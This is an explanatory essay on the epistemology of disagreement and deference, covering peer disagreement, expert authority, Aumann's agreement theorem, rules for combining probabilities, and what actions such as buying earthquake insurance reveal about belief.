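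These objections count against the idea that a judgment completely replaces the evidence. They are weaker against Christensen, who can say that a peer's dissent weakens your reason to think you read the evidence correctly. You still have the evidence, but you can't give it full weight when deciding which of you is right. Weatherson replies that some inferences are so basic that you may go on making them even after losing your reason to think them sound. That might protect simple logic, but most controversial questions depend on much more.

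### Two people who make the same mistake

Kelly has another objection to equal weight. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 30% likely, but two peers misread it, one saying 70% and the other 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, it is now reasonable for them to believe this, although neither had a good reason to before they met. Kelly thinks it can't be that easy to arrive at a reasonable belief. He thinks two people are too few, though he accepts the result for a large group. If many generally reliable people independently made the same error, it would be reasonable for them to trust their shared conclusion.

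In *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping*, Tal sorts the replies into three kinds and rejects them all. Weatherson suggests limiting equal weight to people who initially judged the evidence rationally. Tal says this exempts the people who most need correcting, and compares it to requiring helmets only for cyclists who won't crash. Christensen replies that moving towards a peer is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and can't repair mistakes in reading the rest. Tal objects that this leaves open what people should believe. Compromise also doesn't always seem necessary, because someone who realises she misread the evidence can adopt her peer's answer outright. The third reply is to weigh what the original evidence supports against the disagreement, much as Kelly does. Tal thinks this can leave people holding a belief they have good reason to consider irrational.

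Justin defends conciliation, the policy of moving towards a peer's opinion when you disagree. He divides it into four claims: peers are equally well placed to be accurate, you need independent reasons to dismiss a peer, you should give both opinions equal weight, and evidence that you are unreliable about a question should change what you believe about it. He argues that the worry about shared mistakes is a problem for the last claim. It therefore also affects anyone who thinks that a pilot at risk of oxygen deprivation should doubt her fuel calculations, whether or not her co-pilot got a different answer. This shows that the problem isn't unique to conciliation, but doesn't solve it.

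Justin also responds to the charge that conciliation defeats itself. Philosophers disagree about conciliation, so it seems its supporters should give it up by their own rule. He replies that if belief comes in degrees, supporters could average everyone's opinions and still be fairly confident, as long as there are few strong dissenters. For example, if eight philosophers are at 80% and two are at 10%, the average is 66%. But Justin reports that the view has had a mostly negative reception, so the true average may be much lower.

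### Authorities

When the other person knows far more than you do, some philosophers think you should not weigh your own reasons at all. Joseph Raz developed this idea for law and politics. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority's directive replaces some of your own reasons for acting rather than adding to them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On this *preemption* view, you should believe what the authority believes because you are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out yourself.

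An invented example shows the appeal of deferring to an expert. Suppose an expert is right about yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, you are right 60% of the time, and your errors are unrelated. You will disagree on 42% of questions, and the expert will be right in six out of seven of those. If you always follow the expert, you will be right 90% of the time. If you go with your own answer in a random half of your disagreements, you will be right 75% of the time.

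Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of preemption, thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions with everything else we know. In this example, weighing would never lead you to side against the expert, but it would affect your confidence. You should be 93% sure of the expert's answer when you agree with it and 86% sure when you don't. If you ignored your own opinion, you would be 90% sure both times.

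The disagreement matters more when an expert's verdict seems absurd. Suppose a respected doctor tells you to drink no water for a month. Lackey objects to preemption because, if the doctor's verdict replaces your own reasons, you have no grounds left for rejecting it. Defenders of preemption can reply that anyone who gives such advice is no longer an authority, at least on this occasion. But you can tell that the advice is absurd only by using what you know about water, which the verdict was supposed to replace. If you instead weigh the verdict against your own reasons, what you know about water easily outweighs it.

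Elga's rule gives a more exact test, which is how often this kind of expert would be right when you find the verdict absurd. An expert who says a person can go a month without water would almost never be right. A quantum physicist may nearly always be right, because true claims in that field regularly strike outsiders as absurd.

### How modest to be in general

In 2017 two writers took opposite sides on whether people should defer as a general policy. Gregory Lewis's essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues that on most questions you should pay hardly any attention to which view you find most persuasive, and should adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts. Lewis distinguishes your *independent impression*, which is what you would believe from your own assessment of the arguments before deferring to anyone, from your *all-things-considered view*, which also takes other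 people's conclusions into account. You can still think a question through and argue for your independent impression, while betting on your all-things-considered view.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* argues against this kind of modesty. He thinks you should ask whether the people in charge have any incentive to get the answer right. He says you should hesitate to think a share is mispriced, because anyone who knew it was could make money by trading. But he thought it reasonable to believe that the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, because its decision-makers did not stand to gain personally from better policy. A defender of modesty can reply that recognising bad incentives also takes judgment, and that cranks are very good at finding reasons to distrust experts. The Bank of Japan example also gives only limited support to independent thinking, since Yudkowsky was siding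 with economists who had criticised the bank.

You can refute the experts and still be wrong. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and the experts' favourite has a probability of 60% and the others 10% each. If you refute the favourite, the probability of your own answer rises only to 25%. Buck Shlegeris (2019), in *"Other people are wrong" vs "I am right"*, describes repeatedly making the mistake of trusting his own views too much because other people's arguments were bad. He still thinks most people's arguments about animal farming, economic policy and AI safety were stupid, but he came to see that "my arguments against others were much higher quality than my actual beliefs". He still thought he had been right to worry about AI, but he had been far too confident in one detailed story about how things would go. He adds that people are often bad at explaining why they believe something,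 so if you dismiss everyone with a poor argument, you may miss what they have learned from experience.

### When the other person is a stranger

To apply any of these rules, you need some idea of how good the other person's judgment is. With a stranger, you have to work that out as you go, and the disagreement itself is part of the evidence. Christensen imagines a meteorology student who disagrees with a stranger in a seminar about one claim, then finds that they also disagree about a long list of unrelated claims. He thinks the student should become much less confident after the first disagreement but regain most of that confidence as she discovers more disagreements.

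In his example, 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1%, which come from a bad publisher, are right only 1% of the time. You have good reason to think yours is one of the accurate ones, but you know nothing about the stranger's. If every question has a yes-or-no answer and errors are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

| Disagreements in a row | Chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Chance that yours is right about the first question |
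|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | Over 99% |

After one disagreement, the stranger's almanac is probably still good, and the error could be in either almanac. But two good almanacs would rarely disagree twice in a row, so a second disagreement suggests that the stranger's is bad.

This works only because you are sure your own almanac isn't a bad one. If you had picked it at random too, you would stay at 50% no matter how often the two disagreed. A crank who is equally sure of himself would do the same calculation and dismiss you, so your confidence needs some basis that he lacks, such as a record that other people have checked. If one stranger after another disagrees with you, and they all agree with each other, it's unlikely that they all have bad almanacs, and you have reason to look again at why you trusted yours.

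Sometimes you can't estimate how reliable a stranger is. Christensen describes a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded, and that he learned this from Elvis, whose face appeared in his waffle. The man disputes so many of your beliefs that you have almost no undisputed ones left to judge him by. If you had to revise your beliefs toward those of anyone you couldn't independently show to be less reliable than you, you would have to revise them toward his. Christensen therefore proposes that you revise your beliefs only to the extent that you have good reason to think the other person is sincere, well informed and likely to have reasoned correctly.

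On that proposal, a stranger's disagreement should move you much less than that of the friend at dinner, whose record you know. The drawback is that you could keep your opinions by never finding out whom you are talking to. Suppose you have looked over the footbridge and think it is safe, and a stranger who has also looked it over disagrees. You have little evidence about whether the stranger is your peer. But you could ask what they do for a living, and if they inspect bridges, you should be less sure that it is safe.

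## What is lost when people share conclusions without evidence

Even if you know that people are honest and good at judging evidence, their conclusions may not tell you enough. Suppose you and two advisers all start out thinking a claim is 50% likely. Each adviser then looks into it and tells you it is 80% likely.

If you and two advisers all start at 50%, and each adviser then moves to 80%, each adviser's odds have gone from 1:1 to 4:1, so the evidence each one saw has a likelihood ratio of 4. If their evidence is independent, you can multiply the ratios to get odds of 16:1, or about 94%. If they both read the same report, you should count the ratio only once, which gives 80%. You would hear "80%" twice in either case, so you can't tell from the conclusions alone which answer is right.

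You also need to know what probability the advisers started with. In each row of this table, you and both advisers started with the same probability, and both advisers now say 80%.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio of each adviser's evidence | If they found independent evidence | If they read the same report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 98% | 80% |
| 50% | 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
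| 90% | 0.44 | 64% | 80% |

In the bottom row, both advisers found evidence against the claim, even though "80%" sounds like support for it. If they shared likelihood ratios, as Salamon and Rayhawk advise, you would know which row applies, but not which of the last two columns to use.

### Answers outside the range of the opinions

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls it *synergy* when a revised opinion lies outside the range of the original opinions, as 94% does here. In an example the paper takes from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage, after allowing for the chance of a slip in the calculation. An equally qualified colleague works it out separately and is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging the two figures would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, when the colleague's agreement should clearly raise it.

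Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", where a credence is a degree of belief. If your probability is p and the other person's is q, your new probability is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

This is the same as multiplying your odds by theirs. It gives 94% for two people at 80%, and 99.9% for the two doctors. Unlike averaging, it gives the same result whatever order you meet people in. Someone at 30% who averages with a person at 50% and then with a person at 80% ends up at 60%, but meeting them in the reverse order gives 52.5%. Upco gives 63% in either order.

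Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut for people who can't do the full Bayesian calculation. Its basic form assumes independent evidence, so the 99.9% figure for the doctors holds only if they didn't make the same mistake, such as reading the dose from the same misprinted chart. The basic rule also assumes that everyone started at 50%. For the advisers who came down from 90%, it would still give 94% when the right answer is 64%, although the paper describes a modified rule for people who share background knowledge.

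A single probability also may not show how much evidence someone has. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a result by Franz Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. Suppose you and a stranger both start by treating every possible bias of a bent coin as equally likely. You flip it and get 3 heads and 1 tail, and in separate flips the stranger gets 6 heads and 2 tails. If the stranger tells you how probable they now consider each bias, Upco gives you the same opinion you would have after seeing 9 heads and 3 tails yourself. But if the stranger says only that the next flip has a 70% chance of landing heads, you can't tell whether they flipped the coin 8 times or 800.

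### Aumann's theorem

Some economists think conclusions carry far more information than these examples suggest. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. They write that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", powerful enough to remove any disagreement caused by having different information.

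Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for an event, then those posteriors are equal. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

The proof starts with all the situations that Alice and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. Alice may have different evidence in different situations, but her probability is common knowledge, so it must be the same in all of them. If it is 70%, then the claim has a probability of 70% across all the situations taken together. The same reasoning applies to Bob, who has the same prior over the same situations, so his probability must be 70% too.

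The two advisers can therefore still change their estimates after discovering that they both said 80%. If they both know that their evidence is independent, each will move to 94% on hearing the other's estimate.

The assumptions are demanding. The two hikers who came to the footbridge with different priors would still disagree after telling each other everything. People often disagree openly, so at least one assumption must usually fail. Common knowledge can be slightly imperfect, though. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) describes a later result that if two people nearly have common knowledge of their posteriors, the posteriors must also be close.

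Aumann's theorem assumes that people have common knowledge of each other's probabilities but doesn't explain how they would get it. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that they can get it by taking turns announcing their probabilities. When Alice states her probability, Bob rules out every possibility in which she would have stated a different one, recalculates, and states his own. Alice then does the same. If there are finitely many possibilities, they eventually reach the same number and stay there.

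A conversation in which people share only their probabilities can look very strange before they agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs a case where two people say 1/4 to each other four times in a row and then both jump to 3/4. They were learning all along, because each repeated 1/4 shows that the speaker has not become certain, which rules out some of the evidence the speaker might have had. The paper also proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as nobody contradicts a person who claims to be certain.

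### The two coins

People who share only their conclusions can agree and still be far from what their combined evidence shows. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the two coins match. Alice says 50% whether she sees heads or tails, because Bob's coin is equally likely to be either. Bob says 50% for the same reason. They agree at once, but neither has learned anything about the other's coin, and repeating their estimates won't help. If either said how their own coin landed, the other would know whether the coins match.

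The proof of Aumann's theorem explains why the two people get stuck. The probability they settle on is the one an eavesdropper would reach from their common knowledge, without seeing either person's evidence. If the conversation has revealed nothing, the eavesdropper still holds the prior, so the two people do too.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases "rare", and prove that with probability 1 the announcements lead in one step to the answer the two people would reach by sharing their evidence. If each coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, Alice says 51% when she sees heads and 49% when she sees tails, so Bob can work out which side she saw. But he can do this only if he knows the exact bias and she gives her exact probability. If she rounds to the nearest 5%, she says 50% either way. So even if such cases are rare for ideal reasoners, they may not be rare for people who speak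 in round numbers.

The listener also has to know what kinds of evidence the speaker might have. *Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) considers a hypothesis with two rivals, all three equally likely at first. One expert has ruled out the first rival and another has ruled out the second, so together they could prove the hypothesis. Each tells the other only that the hypothesis is 50% likely. Each can tell from that number that the other has ruled out possibilities that made up a third of the original probability, but not which ones.

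How they revise their estimates depends on what they believe about the overlap in their information. If they assume they have ruled out different possibilities, they both move to 100%. If they wrongly assume that their information came from a single source, they stay at 50%. If they think every degree of overlap from none to complete is equally likely, they settle on 69%. An outsider who saw only the final number couldn't tell which of these had happened. The 1982 result does not cover this case, because it assumes that each person knows what the other could have observed and that the possibilities are finite.

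Even when those conditions hold, people may not make the inference. Osipov and Osipov describe an experiment in which participants traded in a prediction market on the order in which three genes activate each other. When they could learn about each other's clues only through prices, the market failed to combine the clues in half the cases. When everyone could see all the clues, the final price matched the correct probability every time.

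### When agreement does imply accuracy

Alice's coin is worthless to someone who hasn't seen Bob's, but it settles the question for someone who has. By contrast, two people's evidence is *substitutable* if what one person knows is worth no more to someone who already has the other person's evidence than to someone who doesn't. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) prove in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that when two people with substitutable evidence agree, their answer is close to the one they would reach with all their evidence combined.

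They measure the worth of evidence by how much it reduces the expected squared error, where the error is the gap between a probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). A probability of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the claim is true. Suppose each adviser has independent evidence that would by itself move the probability from 50% to either 80% or 20%. The first adviser's evidence reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, and the second's reduces it further to about 0.12. The second helps less than the first, so the evidence is substitutable. With the coins, the first leaves the expected squared error at 0.25 and the second reduces it to zero.

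The condition has to hold at every stage of the conversation, as each person narrows down what the other might have seen. If it does, two people who agree exactly also have the right answer given their combined evidence. The guarantee weakens quickly when they only nearly agree. If they are typically 0.2 percentage points apart, the theorem guarantees only that they are typically within about 32 points of that answer, though they may be much closer in practice.

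In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee that holds for any kind of evidence. When two Bayesians with a common and correct prior agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear rule that uses all the evidence they have between them. A linear rule works like a scorecard that gives each piece of evidence a fixed number of points and adds them up. Many medical risk scores work this way, so the guarantee could be useful to a doctor and a computer model that have different information about a patient. In the two-coin case, though, the best linear rule predicts 50% every time, so the guarantee still holds but is useless.

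Collina and colleagues also show that in some cases, no formula for combining two people's first predictions does as well as a linear rule applied to all the evidence. In those cases, the two people have to keep responding to each other's predictions.

Outside these conditions, people can agree and still be unlikely to be right. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons et al., 2026) studies people who tell each other which action they think is best. In a version of one of its examples, two people each receive a random digit and have to name the last digit of the sum, with a small bonus for correctly answering 0. Each thinks all ten answers are equally likely, so both propose 0 because of the bonus. They agree immediately and are right one time in ten. In a version with three people, they have to name the last digit of the first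 and second person's sum and the last digit of the second and third person's sum. Everyone proposes 0 for both, and they are right one time in a hundred. In both versions, they would always be right if they told each other their digits.

People can also agree long before they have learned what they need. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each get a number from 1 to 100 and know that their numbers are either equal or next to each other. They repeatedly announce whether "same" or "different" seems more likely. An equal pair is slightly more likely than any one neighbouring pair, but every number except 1 and 100 has two neighbours, so at first only someone with 1 or 100 would say "same". If both have 40, they will say "different" 39 times, each time ruling out the numbers at the two ends of the remaining range, and then both say "same". They could have settled it at once by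 saying whether their numbers were odd or even.

"Even" is as short a message as "different", but it describes the evidence rather than the conclusion. Bedaywi and colleagues base their method on this idea. Each person says which of a few prearranged groups their observation falls into, and the person deciding works out the best action from that. If some short conversation would lead to a good decision, a computer can quickly find groups that do nearly as well. The messages may be much longer than the shortest possible ones, but their length doesn't depend on how many things each person might have seen.

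### Acting on a borrowed conclusion

Even a correct conclusion may be hard to use without its reasons. *Dangers of deference* argues that people can't act well on a borrowed opinion, for the same reason that they can't revise it properly. A hiker who knows only that a bridge is unsafe has to choose between crossing it and going home, while one who knows that the third plank is weak can step over it or ask a heavier friend to wait.

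If the two advisers tell you only "80%", you can't work out how far to change your mind when a report they may have used is withdrawn. Suppose you believe their evidence was independent, so you are at 94%. A month later, a research group withdraws one of its reports because the data were faulty. If neither adviser used the report, you should stay at 94%. If one of them relied on it entirely, you should drop to 80%. If both relied on it entirely, you were wrong about their independence and should return to 50%.

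The essay adds that people who expect to defer anyway have less reason to look for new information, and that acting on a belief is discouraging when you can't see for yourself why the action is good. It gives no data on how common these effects are, but anyone who has followed instructions they didn't understand will recognise the discouragement.

*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) describes how Sarah may do worse by deferring to Aditi, even though Aditi would make a better decision than Sarah. There may be too much background for Sarah to explain, or the right decision may involve too much detail for Aditi to pass on. Suppose Sarah asks whether to take a job abroad and doesn't mention that her father is ill. Aditi may give advice that would be excellent if he were well. In the extreme case, Sarah never speaks to Aditi and does what she imagines Aditi would say, based on an article.

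Cotton-Barratt thinks this happens more with questions about what to do than with questions of fact, because decisions depend more on a person's situation. It can happen with facts too. A comment under the essay gives the example of someone who wants to know how human welfare has changed over history and defers to academic historians, most of whom specialize in other questions.

People can also forget whether they accepted a conclusion as true or only agreed to act on it. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes deferring to someone because they know better from deferring because they are in charge. If a manager tells a team to plan for a launch in March, the team can sensibly do so without believing the launch will happen then. But a manager often does know more than the team, so the team can easily start to believe what was only a planning assumption.

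### Why people defer anyway

Sharing all the evidence is often impossible. Frongillo and colleagues imagine an expert on economic history and an expert on monetary policy who want to predict unemployment a year ahead. Telling each other everything they had ever learned would take years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that two such people, if they were ideal Bayesians with a common prior, could come close to agreement in a number of messages that depends only on how close they want to get and how sure they want to be of getting there, not on how much they know.

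Most people can't investigate even a small share of the questions that affect them. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a later essay by the same writer as *Dangers of deference*, lists questions such as whether to get vaccinated, whether safe artificial general intelligence is feasible, and "Do I really have to floss?" It suggests picking one each month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the rest for now. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* goes further, saying that delegating your beliefs is much more efficient and probably more accurate, if you delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians.

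Deferring also lets people work together. Cotton-Barratt points out that the members of a large software project will never all agree on the main design choices, so someone has to be able to decide. A programmer can build part of the system without being convinced the overall design is right. Cotton-Barratt thinks some deference even helps people learn, especially at the start, if they assume what they hear is correct and stay curious about why.

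These replies are convincing when the answer is easy to pass on and nearly the same for everyone. A dentist can tell you to floss without knowing much about you, and you lose little by not knowing the studies. The replies are weaker for a decision like Sarah's, where Aditi would need to hear a good deal before her better judgement could help. They also don't help someone who wants to combine several experts' opinions, because even a reader with no time to study the evidence needs to know whether the experts all read the same report.

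## Why a single observed action is weak evidence of belief

An adviser who says "80%" leaves out the evidence but gives you a number. A stranger who turns back at a footbridge gives you neither. You have to work out what the stranger believes from what they did, and then what the bridge is like from what they believe, and you can go wrong at either step.

Economists often describe the link between belief and action as a threshold. A person acts if

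p × benefit > cost,

where p is the probability they give to whatever would make the action worthwhile. This is the same as p > cost/benefit, so an action shows at most that p was above a certain number. That number depends on what the person wants, what they can afford and what else they could do, and you usually know little about any of these.

### Three homeowners

*Earthquake Insurance* (Palm and Hodgson, 1992) describes a typical California policy of 1990. Insuring a house worth $150,000, excluding land, cost about $300 a year, and the owner bore the first 10% of the loss. If an earthquake destroyed the house, the policy would pay $135,000. Ten years of premiums come to $3,000. If we ignore interest and smaller claims, an owner who cares only about average costs should buy if the chance of losing the house in those ten years is above 3,000/135,000, or about 2.2%.

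Suppose Tom and Ruth both put that chance at 2%. Tom has enough savings to rebuild, so a dollar is worth about as much to him after an earthquake as before. His expected payout is $2,700, less than $3,000, so he doesn't buy. Ruth has nearly all her money in the house, and a dollar after an earthquake would be worth three of today's dollars to her. Buying is worthwhile for her if the chance is above 0.7%, so she buys. Maria has savings like Tom's but thinks the chance is 20%, so she buys too. Ruth makes the same choice as Maria, whose estimate is ten times as high, and a different choice from Tom, who shares her estimate.

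The same act can follow from opposite beliefs. One engineer may join an AI company because she thinks the technology is safe, and another because she thinks it is dangerous and wants to help.

If you already knew that Ruth's estimate was 2%, you would learn nothing more about earthquakes from seeing her buy the policy. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proves this for anyone whose choices depend on the facts only through their beliefs. Such a person's action therefore can't be better evidence about the world than the belief behind it.

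The paper, which is about language models, also derives a test of stated beliefs that works whatever the actor wants. Suppose a doctor writes "20%" as every patient's chance of being ill but orders more scans for those who turn out to be ill. The doctor can't really believe that each patient has a 20% chance, but you would need records of many patients to notice this.

### The likelihood ratio of a purchase

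Suppose your neighbour buys earthquake insurance, and you want to know whether he thinks serious damage to his house is likely. Before he bought it, you thought there was a 20% chance that he was worried. Suppose that among people who decide by the risk, 60% of the worried and 10% of the unworried buy insurance. Other people decide for reasons unrelated to the risk, such as because their policy renews automatically, an agent talked them into it, or everyone else on the street has one. Suppose half of these people have insurance, whether or not they are worried.

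| Share who decide for other reasons | Likelihood ratio of buying | Chance he is worried if he buys | Chance he is worried if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 60% | 10% |
| 25% | 2.9 | 42% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% | 14% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 22% | 18% |

As other motives become more common, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 and your estimate stays close to 20% whatever he does.

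Real figures for California fall in the middle of this range. In 1989, Palm and Hodgson asked homeowners in four counties whether they had earthquake insurance and how likely a major earthquake was to damage their home seriously. The table groups "very likely" with "somewhat likely", and the ratios follow from the survey's percentages. (Two of the printed Los Angeles percentages appear to be in each other's place, and the table switches them back.)

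| County | Insured, among owners who thought damage likely | Insured, among owners who thought it unlikely | Ratio for having insurance | Ratio for having none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa | 31% | 18% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Santa Clara | 58% | 28% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Los Angeles | 48% | 28% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| San Bernardino | 40% | 16% | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The last column shows how strongly a lack of insurance suggests that an owner thinks damage is unlikely. In Santa Clara County, 39% of owners thought damage likely. Learning that an owner had insurance would raise your estimate of the chance that they held this view from 39% to 57%, and learning that they had none would lower it to 27%. Even these ratios may be too high, because the owners gave their opinions after deciding whether to buy, and people who have paid for a policy may convince themselves that they need it.

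### Why inaction is usually weaker

In all four counties, having no insurance was weaker evidence about belief than having it. The same is true of most things that few people do. If a fraction a of believers and a smaller fraction b of non-believers act, inaction is the weaker evidence whenever a + b is less than 1. When nearly everyone acts, action is the weaker evidence. For example, if everyone in an office takes the lift except one person who always uses the stairs, you can infer more about that person's beliefs than about anyone else's.

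*California earthquake insurance unpopularity* (Pothon, Gueguen and colleagues, 2019) reports that no more than 16% of the state's homeowners had held earthquake insurance in any year since 2002. Yet earlier surveys had found that uninsured owners also felt vulnerable and tended to overestimate their losses in a major earthquake. Pothon and colleagues attribute the low take-up to price. In their model, getting every owner to buy would require the average premium to fall from $980 to $160 a year, or most people to believe that a devastating earthquake was imminent.

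People who do nothing may also have an alternative that you can't see. Hartford Business Journal's *3 reasons why Californians shun quake insurance* describes Jason Simpson, a programmer near Los Angeles who bought a $690,000 home in 2008 with a 3% down payment. When prices fell, he owed more than the house was worth. He saw no reason to spend $1,200 a year insuring it, because he would have walked away from the mortgage after a big earthquake. Once prices had recovered and he had extended the house, he got ready to buy insurance. A neighbour might have thought he had become more afraid of earthquakes, when in fact he had more to lose.

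### Belief or preference?

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that choices alone often can't separate what people expect from what they want, so collecting more data on choices may not solve the problem. His example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that people care about fairness. But a selfish proposer may also offer half if he fears that the responder would reject less.

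Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer. With $12 to share, the offers are as follows.

| The proposer thinks the chance of acceptance rises | Cares only about own payoff | Cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $3 | $6 |
| From 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| From 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for everything | $6 | $8 |

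Four of the six offer $6, so someone who sees that offer can't tell which of the four made it. A wrong assumption about beliefs can also lead to a wrong conclusion about motives. Economists who study why young people go to college usually have to assume what students expect to earn. Manski showed that researchers who wrongly assume students consider their own ability when estimating their future earnings may also wrongly conclude that students don't care about earnings.

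Even a complete record of someone's bets may not be enough to identify their beliefs. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think there is a 10% chance that he won't recover. But she might value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If it would be worth twice as much to her then, she must think the chance is 2/11, or about 18%, and if nine times as much, 50%. Whatever probability between 0 and 1 we assume, some set of values would lead her to make the same choices among all possible bets.

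Tsakas proposes a way around this. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug, and his wife doesn't know whether he got it. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no stake in which treatment he had. You can therefore offer her bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Suppose the bets show that she would think it 60% likely that he had the drug if he recovered, and one-third likely if he didn't. She must then believe that he had a 75% chance of recovery with the drug and a 50% chance without it. The method works, but it requires a series of carefully designed bets, and a passer-by sees only a single choice that wasn't designed to reveal beliefs.

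Motives can also mislead you about the facts. Finkelstein and McGarry, in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, studied about 5,000 Americans, with an average age of 78, who had said in 1995 how likely they were to enter a nursing home within five years. People who gave higher probabilities were more likely to enter one and slightly more likely to have insurance against the cost. Someone who said 50% was about four percentage points more likely to be insured than someone who said zero. But people with insurance entered nursing homes less often than people without it, by about five points. Wealthy people and cautious people, such as those who always wore seat belts, bought more insurance and needed less care. Among people to whom insurers would have assigned the same risk, the gap between the insured and the uninsured was too small to distinguish from chance.

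These insurance buyers are an exception to the rule that belief screens off action, which means that once we know what someone believes, their action gives us no further evidence about the facts. The rule assumes that a person's preferences are unrelated to those facts, but here the caution that led people to buy insurance was also a sign that they would stay healthy.

### Who you see acting

You can also go wrong by seeing only some of the people who made the choice. Suppose 100 owners of similar houses estimate the chance of losing their home. Ninety say 1%, five say 0.2% and five say 10%, for an average of 1.4%. If owners buy insurance only when their estimate is above 2.2%, only the last five buy it. If you hear about the purchases but not about the decisions not to buy, you learn only about the five owners who think the chance is 10%. Even though all five acted sincerely, they leave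 you with an estimate about seven times the group's average.

People also choose where to be. Most people at a meeting about earthquake safety will have stocked up on water and bolted down their bookcases. That is only weak evidence about earthquakes, since people who weren't worried would have stayed at home. Employers face a similar problem. Spence (1973) notes in *Job Market Signaling* that if some kinds of people never apply, employers get no data that could correct a mistaken belief about them, so discrimination can persist.

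Habit and social pressure weaken the evidence further. Someone who renews an earthquake policy they took out fifteen years ago may not have thought about the risk since. According to Pothon and colleagues, neighbours, estate agents and the media influence how people see the risk, and buyers who copy each other add little independent evidence.

### Choices that reveal more

The footbridge and the insurance policy each offer two options, so people with very different beliefs end up doing the same thing. *Inferring beliefs from actions* (Arieli and Mueller-Frank, 2017) shows that, for almost any continuous set of preferences, a person's best action reveals their exact belief if and only if no available action is isolated, meaning that every action has others arbitrarily close to it. A bet on which you can stake any amount meets this condition, but a choice between buying and not buying insurance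 doesn't.

Suppose someone can bet any share of her wealth at even odds, and she wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, a common way to model caution. If she thinks her probability of winning is p, and p is above one half, her best stake is a share 2p − 1 of her wealth. At 60% she stakes a fifth, and at 75% she stakes half. You can infer her belief from her stake, but only because you know her preferences. A stranger who stakes a tenth might have the same preferences and a belief of 55%, or might always stake half as much as she would and have a belief of 60%.

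Watching the same person many times also helps. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024) study what an observer can infer from how often someone takes each action. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and Omar takes an umbrella whenever he thinks rain is at least 50% likely. If he updates correctly, his estimates of the chance of rain must average 20% across all days, so he can't take the umbrella on more than 40% of them. If he takes it on 30% of days, his average estimate on those days is between 50% and 67%. If he takes it on half of all days, the weather forecast can't be his only reason, and perhaps he also uses it as a walking stick.

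A change in behaviour can also be useful evidence. If Omar looks at his phone and goes back for his umbrella, you can guess that he now thinks rain is more likely, even if you don't know how much he dislikes getting wet. *Subjective inference* (2025) studies this kind of evidence, which can show which way a belief moved but not where it started, where it ended or how far it moved. You still have to assume that nothing else changed, which was false in Simpson's case.

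### Why deeds can be more credible than words

Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities instead of inferring them from their choices, as many economic surveys have done since the early 1990s. But people aren't always good at answering. Almost half of the people in Finkelstein and McGarry's data put their chance of entering a nursing home at exactly zero, and another 14% said 50%. Finkelstein and McGarry suggest that many people may not think in probabilities at all. Another problem is that a stranger who says a bridge is safe loses nothing if you fall through it, so you have reason to pay more attention to whether the stranger walks across it.

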